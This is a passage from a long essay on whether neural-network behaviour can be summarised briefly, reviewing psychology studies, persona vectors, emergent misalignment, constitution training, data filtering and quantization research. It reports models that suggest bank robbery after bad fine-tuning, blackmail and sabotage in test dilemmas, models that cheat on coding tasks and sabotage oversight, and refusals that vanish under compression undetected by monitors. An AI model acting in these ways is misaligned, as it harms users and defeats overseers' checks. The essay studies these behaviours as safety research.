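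The positive case relies on what physicists call separation of scales. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand from its beams and joints, without tracking how the crystals in the steel vibrate, because those vibrations affect the bridge only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. Vaintrob thinks networks may be similar, with simple operations at the lowest level and behaviors such as deception at a much higher one. If only a handful of high-level behaviors are active on any token, checking each token for deception could take little compute. Researchers have found single directions in a model's activity that control refusal or character traits, which is consistent with this view.

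Hendrycks and Hiscott make nearly the same comparison when they recommend studying weather systems instead of molecules. They disagree with Vaintrob mostly about where to start. They would begin with high-level behavior, while Vaintrob thinks that even clumsy experiments on small parts tend to lead a science to the right concepts eventually. Vaintrob also accepts that current methods may be on the wrong track and that powerful AI may arrive before better methods do, and gives none of these hopeful stories more than even odds.

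The reply works against a blanket argument but not against the narrower argument about edge cases, because separation of scales can break down outside ordinary conditions. Bridges, for example, have collapsed because of a small crack in a single part, which a calculation that assumed sound beams and joints would have left out.

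## Studies of how people use explanations when there are exceptions

Whether an explanation helps also depends on how people use it. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a remark by the psychologist Bob Rehder about overlooked exceptions. Rehder and two colleagues had tested the idea in the laboratory and found a narrower effect than his remark suggests.

### Vehicles for hot and cold climates

In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder asked 240 people to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two kinds, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own color, a feature that suggested a cold or a hot climate (such as heavy insulation or use on safaris), and three irrelevant features (such as the number of doors). Participants guessed a vehicle's kind, saw the right answer and studied it for seven seconds. They continued until they got all ten right in one round or had completed 15 rounds.

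During the study time, half of the participants had to explain aloud why the vehicle might be a Dax or a Kez, while the other half said whatever they were thinking. For half of each group, climate correctly predicted the category of all ten vehicles. For the rest, two of the ten were exceptions. Participants could also classify every vehicle by color, but only if they had memorized the colors of all ten. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Why does explaining help learning?* (2010), gives the full results.

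| | No exceptions: explained | No exceptions: thought aloud | Two exceptions: explained | Two exceptions: thought aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got all ten right within 15 rounds | 93% | 88% | 48% | 75% |
| Average number of rounds | 6.9 | 7.9 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Accuracy when shown only a climate feature | 83% | 74% | 70% | 60% |
| Accuracy when shown only a color | 78% | 83% | 81% | 89% |
| Mentioned climate as a difference | 62% | 43% | 28% | 10% |
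| Mentioned color as a difference | 37% | 57% | 45% | 70% |

With no exceptions, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With two exceptions, more than half of the explainers never got all ten right, compared with a quarter of the others. In both cases, the explainers learned the climate pattern better and the colors worse than the others did.

The two exceptions changed from round to round, so nobody could learn the climate rule and then memorize its exceptions. People could get a perfect score only by using the colors. The experiment therefore tested whether people keep using a rule they cannot fix, which differs somewhat from having a good rule and needing to remember where it fails.

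A second experiment, with 164 people, kept the exceptions fixed. Participants learned which of ten fictional people often gave to charity. For some participants, age and personality each predicted this perfectly, while for others each had two exceptions. This time the comparison group knew that they would have to explain the behavior later, so both groups had the same reason to expect a pattern. When there were exceptions, the explainers made about half a standard deviation more errors than the comparison group. They still did worse on the exceptions in the fifth and last round. The evidence that explaining did more harm on the exceptions than on the other people fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

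*Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (2011), by the same three researchers, reports a weaker effect in an earlier version of the charity task. Among 188 participants, explaining seemed to increase early errors on the exceptions, but not significantly (p = 0.085). The difference shrank with practice and did not appear in the tests afterwards. Williams and colleagues say that they chose conditions likely to produce the effect, and that ignoring exceptions can help people learn when the data are noisy.

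In all of these experiments, people made up their own explanations while they learned from ten examples. Someone who reads a finished explanation of a network is in a different position, because its writer can list the exceptions. Anyone given a card listing the ten colors could have sorted the vehicles without studying them. The results are more of a warning to researchers who write explanations, because they may keep a simple account of a neuron after seeing that account fail.

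### Exceptions that people notice

Explaining can also make people less willing to settle for a rule with exceptions. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), Williams and Lombrozo had people study eight robots of two kinds. An obvious rule classified six of them correctly and a subtler one classified all eight. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind were more likely to find the subtler rule.

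In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo investigated what explainers dislike about exceptions. They showed online participants eight creatures that ate either flies or crabs. Creatures on land ate flies and creatures in water ate crabs, with two exceptions. Snout direction predicted all eight diets but was harder to notice. For some participants, the two exceptions had nothing in common. For others, both were green newborns, which hatch in the opposite environment, so habitat and age together also predicted every diet.

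In the first experiment, with 319 participants after exclusions, people who had to explain the diets found the snout rule more often than people who just wrote down their thoughts. The researchers did not detect a weaker effect when the exceptions were predictable. This suggests that explainers wanted more than correct predictions, which the newborn rule should have given them. The result is not conclusive, because the effect was not significant among the participants who saw newborns. A second experiment, with 103 participants after exclusions, again found an effect of explaining when the researchers combined both groups.

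Predictable exceptions bothered people less. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the snout rule 2.39 points above the habitat rule when the exceptions were arbitrary, but only 1.22 points above it when the exceptions were newborns. People seem to accept an imperfect rule more readily when its exceptions follow a rule of their own. This is encouraging for explanations that identify a group of cases they don't cover, as long as the model's edge cases form such groups.

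The number of exceptions also matters. In *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies* (2012), Williams, Walker and Lombrozo had 275 adults work out how a university ranked students from different courses. The university ranked students by their distance from the class average, relative to the typical distance in that class. A student 6 points above average in a class where 3 points is typical would outrank one 8 points above average in a class where 8 is typical. Many people start from simpler ideas, such as ranking by raw score.

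All participants studied five ranked pairs of students. When four pairs contradicted the simpler ideas, explaining helped people learn the real rule. When only one pair did, explaining made no significant difference, and the explainers improved slightly less than the others. Seeing four contradictions instead of one did not significantly help participants who weren't prompted to explain.

Researchers usually encounter rare cases one at a time, which is when explaining helps least. Collecting a component's failures and trying to explain them together might work better, but none of these studies tested that on neural networks.

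### The broken leg

People can also misuse an explanation by seeing exceptions where there are none. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas generally did at least as well. Meehl allowed for cases in which the expert knows something the formula leaves out. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but the family doctor knows that the professor has just broken a leg, nobody should trust the formula, even though it is usually right.

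In criminal justice, officials often calculate a score for someone's risk of reoffending and may then overrule it. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 597 young people in Québec. Staff are supposed to override the score only in exceptional cases, but they did so in 32.5% of all cases, raising the risk level in 30.3% and lowering it in about 2%.

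Parent and colleagues report that earlier studies found overrides make the scores less accurate. One of those studies is Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018), whose title refers to Meehl's example. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen and colleagues cite more than 60 years of research in which formulas predicted better than unstructured judgment. They note that the official has usually seen the score before overriding it, so an override is not pure judgment.

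A third of all cases can hardly be exceptional, and real broken-leg exceptions should sometimes lower a person's risk. Staff may have raised so many scores because they feared blame if someone they had rated low-risk reoffended, in which case the overrides reflect caution more than special knowledge.

Frequent overrides can make predictions much less accurate. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 750 right. If an expert reverses 300 of them at random, 225 right answers become wrong and 75 wrong answers become right, so accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. To break even, the expert has to pick cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, twice its usual error rate. An expert who reverses only ten predictions, all of them wrong because of real broken legs, raises accuracy to 76%.

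The same arithmetic limits what the override studies can show. If officials made ten excellent overrides and 290 poor ones, average accuracy would still fall. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) explains that Meehl's result holds for problems with a few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, where people judge predictions by their average accuracy. The argument from rare cases concerns mistakes that this measure hides.

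Someone explaining a network can also check a suspected exception more easily than a parole officer can. They can run the network on the input and see whether it breaks its usual rule. A parole officer has to wait years to learn whether someone reoffends, and the outcome depends partly on chance. Still, the record of overrides suggests that a short rule with a general warning to use judgment in unusual cases conveys exceptions poorly. It would be safer to say which cases are unusual.

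### Kepler's laws and a stenographer's shorthand

Naming those cases makes an explanation longer, and some theorists think that understanding something means describing it briefly. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended a similar view in 2018, arguing that people understand something to the extent that they can use their representation of it to get useful information from a shorter description.

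Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reply in *Why We Care About Understanding* by comparing two ways of compressing Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations. Johannes Kepler reduced them to three laws. A clever stenographer could also have shortened them by abbreviating recurring terms, but only Kepler's laws help anyone predict where Venus will be. Wilkenfeld could answer that the shorthand yields no new useful information, but then usefulness matters as much to the definition as brevity does.

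On Queloz and Beckmann's account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. People don't need to store separately what such a model lets them predict, so compression is a by-product of understanding. The stenographer has also grasped a structure, but it is the structure of Brahe's notation.

Compressed descriptions of networks differ in the same way. Rounding a network's weights produces a smaller file but doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do, so it resembles the shorthand. The trigonometric account of the network that learned modular addition is closer to Kepler's laws, because a person can use it to work out the network's answers.

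Queloz and Beckmann also ask why people want their explanations to be so short. Limited memory is part of the reason, but they think that social life pushes further in the same direction. People need to judge quickly whom to trust, so experts benefit from being able to show what they understand in a few sentences. Teachers need something they can pass on. Queloz and Beckmann express the trade-off by extending the minimum description length principle. A person looks for the model M that minimizes

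L(D|M) + λ L(M),

where D is the data, ideally including future data, and λ is the weight a person gives to having a short model. With λ equal to 1 and past data only, this is the ordinary principle.

The weight λ has a large effect on rare patterns. In the earlier example of a million cases, another 1,000-bit rule was worth stating if it covered more than about 150 exceptions. If λ is 10, it has to cover about 1,500. A pattern that governs 500 cases would then be left out of the explanation, even though it is real and stating it would shorten the full message. The explanations people like to teach are therefore a poor guide to how much structure there is.

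The shortest principles are not always the easiest to use, either. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" with a single symbol, ↑, where A ↑ B means that A and B are not both true. In 1917 Jean Nicod reduced the axioms of propositional logic to a single formula in this notation. But "A or B" then becomes

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B),

and longer statements soon become unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann use the example to show that a smaller set of basic terms can make everything people want to say with it longer. A slightly longer explanation in familiar terms may be the better one.

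Queloz and Beckmann describe networks as having "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is hard to show or teach. They expect this of any system trained only to predict accurately. If they are right, networks are hard to read partly because nothing in their training pushes them to be readable. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers partly fit this idea, since they were easier to read but predicted less well for their size. Queloz and Beckmann's account is philosophical, and they did not test how much of people's taste for simplicity comes from social life.

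*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) likewise defines understanding in terms of models that capture real regularities and support prediction. By this definition, a system that has only memorized its data understands nothing. Freeborn thinks networks often do understand, but in a fractured way, through many pieces that each work locally instead of a few general principles. An accurate account of such a network would be more like a long list of specific entries than a few short laws.

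### Looking up exceptions

People can use a reference book without memorizing it. Physicians don't memorize every rare disease, and judges don't know every earlier case. As Thane Ruthenis remarked, nobody can memorize Wikipedia but anyone can use it. If an index has 16 headings at each level, a reader can reach any of about a million entries in five choices. A list of tens of thousands of exceptions could be practical for the same reason, although it would be far too long to be a simple explanation.

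This works only if the reader can tell from the case itself which entry applies. Newborn creatures are green, so a reader can recognize one and look up the entry for newborns before predicting what it eats. An entry headed "inputs on which the network is wrong" would be useless, because the reader would already need to know the answer to tell whether the entry applied.

Each entry also has to make sense on its own. A written judgment usually sets out the facts and the reasoning, so a lawyer can follow it without reading thousands of others. Shapiro's chess rules also made sense individually, because each of the nine trees dealt with one small question. Apple's researchers built a memory bank indexed by topic, but its entries are blocks of weights that nobody can read.

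Finally, the entries must rarely affect one another. A reference book on 1,000 drugs needs 1,000 entries for their separate effects, but there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million sets of three. The book stays usable because most pairs do not interact, and many of those that do interact have a common cause. If one drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down several others, one entry about the enzyme covers all of those pairs.

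Language models often seem to fail this condition. In a bag of heuristics, each entry would be short, but the answer would depend on the sum of thousands of them. With the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 300 features were active on an average token, or nearly 45,000 pairs. Most of those pairs may not matter, but an index of individual features would not show which ones do.

Even a good index doesn't help people who don't think to check it. A physician who mistakes a rare disease for the flu has no reason to look up the rare disease, and in the charity experiment, people who had settled on a pattern kept applying it to the exceptions. Software could solve this problem by automatically checking every input against the index, as long as the entries describe cases in terms a program can test.

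An index is also much more useful for answering questions about one case than about all of them. Someone who wants to know whether a model ever does a certain thing has to read every entry. At a minute each, a million entries would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A program could search them far faster, but it could still miss behavior that arises from interactions, as ARC warned in the case of deception.

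## Experiments that locate safety-relevant behavior inside models

People might not need to search through a million entries if the part of a model that sets its aims were small and separate from the rest. Some people who accept that a capable model must contain an enormous number of facts propose such a division. They would let the model's knowledge of the world stay unreadable, since a system that knows more than people do is bound to contain things people don't understand. But they argue that its values could be simple enough to check or even replace. For example, "Don't deceive the user" is a short rule, however many subjects the user asks about.

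The division is not entirely clean. Following a rule against helping people make weapons takes a lot of knowledge, because the model has to recognize requests for such help, including disguised ones. It also has to know that a programmer who asks how to kill a process isn't asking how to kill a person. So even a short rule can be hard to apply in many rare cases. For the proposal to work, researchers have to find a model's values and then use them to predict its behavior on both ordinary and unusual inputs.

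### Directions for malice, flattery and humor

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Like a feature in a sparse autoencoder, a persona vector is a list of several thousand numbers that can be added to the activity at one layer to push it in that direction.

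Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to find one. They write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and collect the model's responses to a set of questions under both. A second language model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they discard any that fail either test. For the rest, they record the activity at one layer, averaged over the words of the response. The persona vector is

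v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it).

Whatever the two sets of responses share, such as English grammar and the subjects of the questions, largely cancels out.

To check that v affects behavior, they add it to the model's activity h while the model responds to 20 new, neutral questions:

h → h + c × μ × v/‖v‖.

Here μ is the typical size of the activity, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and c sets the strength of the push. If the push raises the responses' malice scores, the direction has some influence on malice. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran random and shuffled controls and compared the scores with human ratings.

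They applied this method to OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, at 17 points during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining still changed the behavior of the finished assistant, even though they pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). Malice reached its full effect early, while humor had barely emerged by the end.

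A vector of a few thousand numbers can thus make the responses of a model with billions of weights more malicious across many subjects. But the vector can be this short only because the knowledge of what a malicious person would do with a lost wallet, or with a patient's medical records, is spread through the model's weights. Different ways of eliciting a trait also produced different vectors, each of which worked but emphasized different aspects of the trait.

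Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried the method on 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 for it before steering and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the model started below 70 and steering added at least 10. They called the rest intractable.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
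|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

Evil was one of the intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write malicious responses, so the standard method had none to compare with the harmless ones. But a vector that Zeng and colleagues took from a fine-tuned version of the same model did bring out the trait. An auditor who looks for a dangerous trait with the standard method and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the model lacks it.

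The method also reveals little about how a model maintains its good behavior. When acting as agents, both models showed all nine agentic traits by default, including ethical behavior, and steering raised those scores by less than four points on average. Traits also don't always combine predictably. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward two steerable traits at once, the model sometimes showed neither. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites similar complications from research on personality, where directions detected traits well but changed them less reliably, and directions for different traits were not independent.

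Refusal also seems to be compact. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) cites findings that refusal depends on a small number of directions.

### Bad car advice and bank robbery

If a model has a general disposition that is easy to change, training it to do one bad thing might make it behave worse in other areas too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes such an effect, which Betley and colleagues found in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. The models began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear when the code was secure or when the training data presented the flawed code as educational. Since flawed code alone was not enough to cause it, the models had probably learned something about the kind of assistant that would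 give a user such code without disclosing the flaws.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice on health, law, careers, car maintenance and other subjects. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about cars, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

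To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They added each feature to the original model to see whether its answers became malicious. They then subtracted the most promising features from the misaligned models to see whether their answers improved. This left ten features. The most powerful, which they called a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined.

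Picking ten features out of 2.1 million takes about 190 bits, which is a very short description of a broad change in behavior if one already has the autoencoder. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got comparable results with four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

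Other evidence suggests that this disposition takes very little information to switch on. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a grader gave higher scores to the model's own wrong answers, and training included no written examples of bad answers. A score carries far less information than a written example, yet the models still became broadly misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by Turner, Soligo and their co-authors in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix only by the product of two lists of numbers. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, that means 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

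The effect is less consistent than these results imply. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions would do so from the model's activity before the harmful training, so the unevenness is not just noise. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalized, models could go back and forth between the aligned and misaligned states. The paper also reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scores can change substantially when a different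 judge rates the same answers.

The steering experiments are still good evidence that a compact disposition exists, because the interventions worked in both directions and in several models. They are weaker evidence that anyone could use it to predict a particular answer, because knowing that a feature makes a model misbehave on 62% of prompts is not enough to identify those prompts. Some bad behavior may not depend on a general disposition. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

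### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

Developers try to put the same kind of spread to good use by teaching a model a few principles and hoping that it applies them everywhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which Claude is working as an agent with a strong goal and has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often it took the opportunity.

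| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behavior in nearly the same situation had only a modest effect, but adding the reasons for that behavior made a large difference. The conversations with users worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using 1/28 as much text, even though the user faced the temptation in these conversations and Claude only gave advice.

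Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated assessment that covers many other kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best on it, while training on dilemmas like those in the test helped little. Anthropic's released models differ in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. A short description based only on the blackmail results would be the same for both models and wrong about one of them.

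In another experiment, the team trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results fit the idea that a model has a general character that short principles can shape, but they don't show that the constitution describes the model. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why their methods work, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in untested situations.

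### How far thirty principles go

Instead of writing principles and training a model on them, researchers can also start from a large set of judgments and look for the principles behind it. Developers collect such judgments by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues treat the search as a compression problem. They look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes

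agreement(people's choices, a language model's choices when it follows c).

A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes principles that might explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges near-duplicates, tests how well each remaining principle predicts people's choices, and keeps the best as a constitution. To check that the principles mattered, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the choices in one dataset. A language model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 61% with one.

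In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a preference dataset a list of 30 principles can reproduce, using three datasets and six combinations of models. They applied each list in two ways, either having a language model read all the principles and decide, or taking a majority vote across the principles. They also tried a refined method that rewrites weak principles based on where they fail.

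| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people when a language model decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Agreement with people when the majority wins | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two procedures | 73.4% | 78.4% |

The principles predict 65% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so they help only a little. Recording 10,000 choices takes 10,000 bits without the principles and about 9,340 with them, not counting the principles themselves. If each principle takes 100 bits to write down, the list adds 3,000 bits, so using it shortens the total record only after some 45,000 choices.

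Some of what is missing is surely noise, since people disagree about which response is better. As with the arrests in Rudin's example, no model could predict those choices, however complex. But there are also signs of a long tail. In Findeis and colleagues' results, a preference for overly long responses applied to 97% of the comparisons from one dataset but predicted only 57% of those choices correctly. In another dataset, a preference for numbered lists applied to only 12% of the comparisons but predicted 73% of those choices correctly.

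A list of principles also leaves out how to weigh them against each other. When Clifford and colleagues asked different language models which response a given principle favored, the models agreed 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated judgments by the same model. They conclude that one has to evaluate a constitution together with the system that applies it. This weakens the claim that values can be described briefly, because the system that applies the principles to hard cases is a large model. But the study's datasets cover all kinds of preferences, including tastes in style. A list of principles might do better on a narrow safety question, such as whether a response contains a threat.

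### Leaving dangerous facts out

A model with excellent values can still be dangerous if it knows how to make a biological weapon and someone tricks it into helping. That risk comes from the model's factual knowledge, which the proposed division leaves unread. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such facts out of language models with 6.9 billion weights by filtering the training data and training from scratch. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords related to biological weapons, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier and restored those judged harmless.

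The models answered biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are not themselves dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. Their scores on other subjects did not drop. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Existing safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

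Other researchers had filtered out toxic text to make models less toxic, with much poorer results. Some of their models became easier to manipulate into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A scientific fact is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that never reads them doesn't learn it. But a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, from almost anything, because neither requires precise knowledge. Emergent misalignment fits this explanation, since a model trained on bad advice about cars came up with a bank robbery without needing examples of one.

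If they are right, the division between values and knowledge is real, at least in how models acquire them. The experiment also weakens the argument from rare cases in one respect, because it shows that a short description can cover what is missing from a long list of facts. Nobody listed the facts in the filtered models or read their weights, but we can still say in one sentence that the models lack detailed knowledge of a particular part of biology.

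This description holds only if no one supplies the dangerous information in the prompt, because the filtered models could still use it. Developers also have to know in advance which subject is dangerous and control the training data, so the method doesn't help someone who receives a finished model and wants to know what is in it.

### Refusals after compression

In experiments that compress models by quantization, refusals have often disappeared first. If values were compact, they might instead be expected to survive compression while rare facts disappeared.

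*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six small language models with the originals. In nine versions, the quality of ordinary responses improved or fell by no more than two percentage points, but the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by at least 12 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods that store each weight in 4 bits.

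| Model | Compression | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K (about 2 bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Gentler compression, to 5 bits or more, changed the refusal rate by less than three points. The quality score measures how closely a response resembles a reference text. It is a doubtful measure of ability, because it rose by more than eight points when a model lost most of its precision. Truthfulness and resistance to bias rose and fell with quality in some models and moved the opposite way in others.

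Xu and colleagues used a better measure of general ability, perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. They left the weights unchanged and rounded the numbers a model stores about the text it has read so far. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Llama 3.1 showed the reverse pattern at 3 bits, becoming much worse at predicting text but losing only 1.7% of its refusals. Gemma 2 lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. No level of rounding was safe for all eleven models, which ranged from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

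Xu and colleagues attribute these losses to how compact refusal is. Perplexity reflects all of a model's activity, while refusal depends on a small part of it, which they estimate is 100 to 1,000 times more sensitive to rounding error. In some models, the numbers that matter for refusal are small and are rounded on the same scale as much larger ones. Suppose one number varies over a range of 100 units and another, which matters for refusal, over a range of 5. Rounding to 4 bits divides the larger range into 15 steps of about 6.7 units, so the smaller number ends up with one or two possible values. With its own scale, its steps would be a third of a unit. Finer scales like this helped in some models, but in others the team had to keep the most important layers at full precision. With the right remedy, they recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

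Lost refusals resemble the rare facts that disappear when engineers prune a network, because an average over ordinary inputs hides both losses. But unlike a set of rare facts, refusing harmful requests is a regular behavior that a short sentence can describe, though the model needs it only occasionally. A part of a model can therefore matter in rare situations without being a list of exceptions. This weakens the argument that rare cases must be complex, but it also means that a simple behavior is no safer from compression than a list of facts.

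Compression can also bring knowledge back. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that, after quantization, models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information they had been trained to forget. That information must still have been in the weights. Quantization would not bring back facts that had been filtered out of the training data.

One of Kadadekar's results is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a model's values by looking inside it. In every version with 4-bit weights, the direction associated with refusal had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, even when the model had lost most of its refusals. A direction is an average over many prompts, so errors that differ from one prompt to the next may cancel out in the average and still change the model's response to each prompt. An inspector who compared only the directions would have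 approved all of these models. A cruder check on behavior, based on how the models opened their refusals, worked better. It flagged the nine dangerous versions and a tenth borderline one while clearing about half of the 45, although Kadadekar had calibrated it on the same models.

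## Tests and incidents involving rare inputs

Checks on behavior are also limited, because nobody can test a model on as many inputs as its users will give it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model gives a billion responses a day and an explanation correctly predicts 99.9% of them, it still fails to predict a million a day. Most of those may be harmless, but a failure that occurs once in ten million responses would happen about a hundred times a day, and a test with 1,000 queries would have only a 0.01% chance of revealing it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in use.

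How well an explanation can predict such failures depends on why they are rare. If an unusual input nearly always makes the model fail, a description of that input is enough to predict the failure. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a common input may also make a model fail once in a million tries. In that case, people can at best predict how often the model will fail.

### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

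The argument from rare cases assumes that capable models handle rare cases well, since that is the supposed purpose of their complexity. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy but that at least one AI model had answered wrongly. In one question, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

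The researchers wrote new questions and kept those that at least one model in a small panel got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question with different names, wording or layout but the same logic. They dropped any question that fewer than three of four people could solve, along with its variants. That left 251 families, each made up of a question and its variants. A further check for problems such as ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers removed 115 families, so the final exam has 136 families of four questions each.

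Every model answered every question six times. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

which is 1 for a perfect record but only 1/3 after a single mistake. Multiplying these values for the four questions in a family gives the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they had only an 86% chance of getting all sixteen right.

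The third column below gives the chance of sixteen correct answers if every attempt had the same independent chance of going wrong.

| Model | Right on a single try | Sixteen in a row, if errors were independent | Sixteen in a row, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
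| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it got right on only some tries.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often from misjudging a position or miscounting objects. This short description covers most of the errors but is not very useful for predicting them, because 58% of the questions include an image. Someone who distrusted every answer about an image would distrust more than half of the exam to catch roughly three-quarters of the errors.

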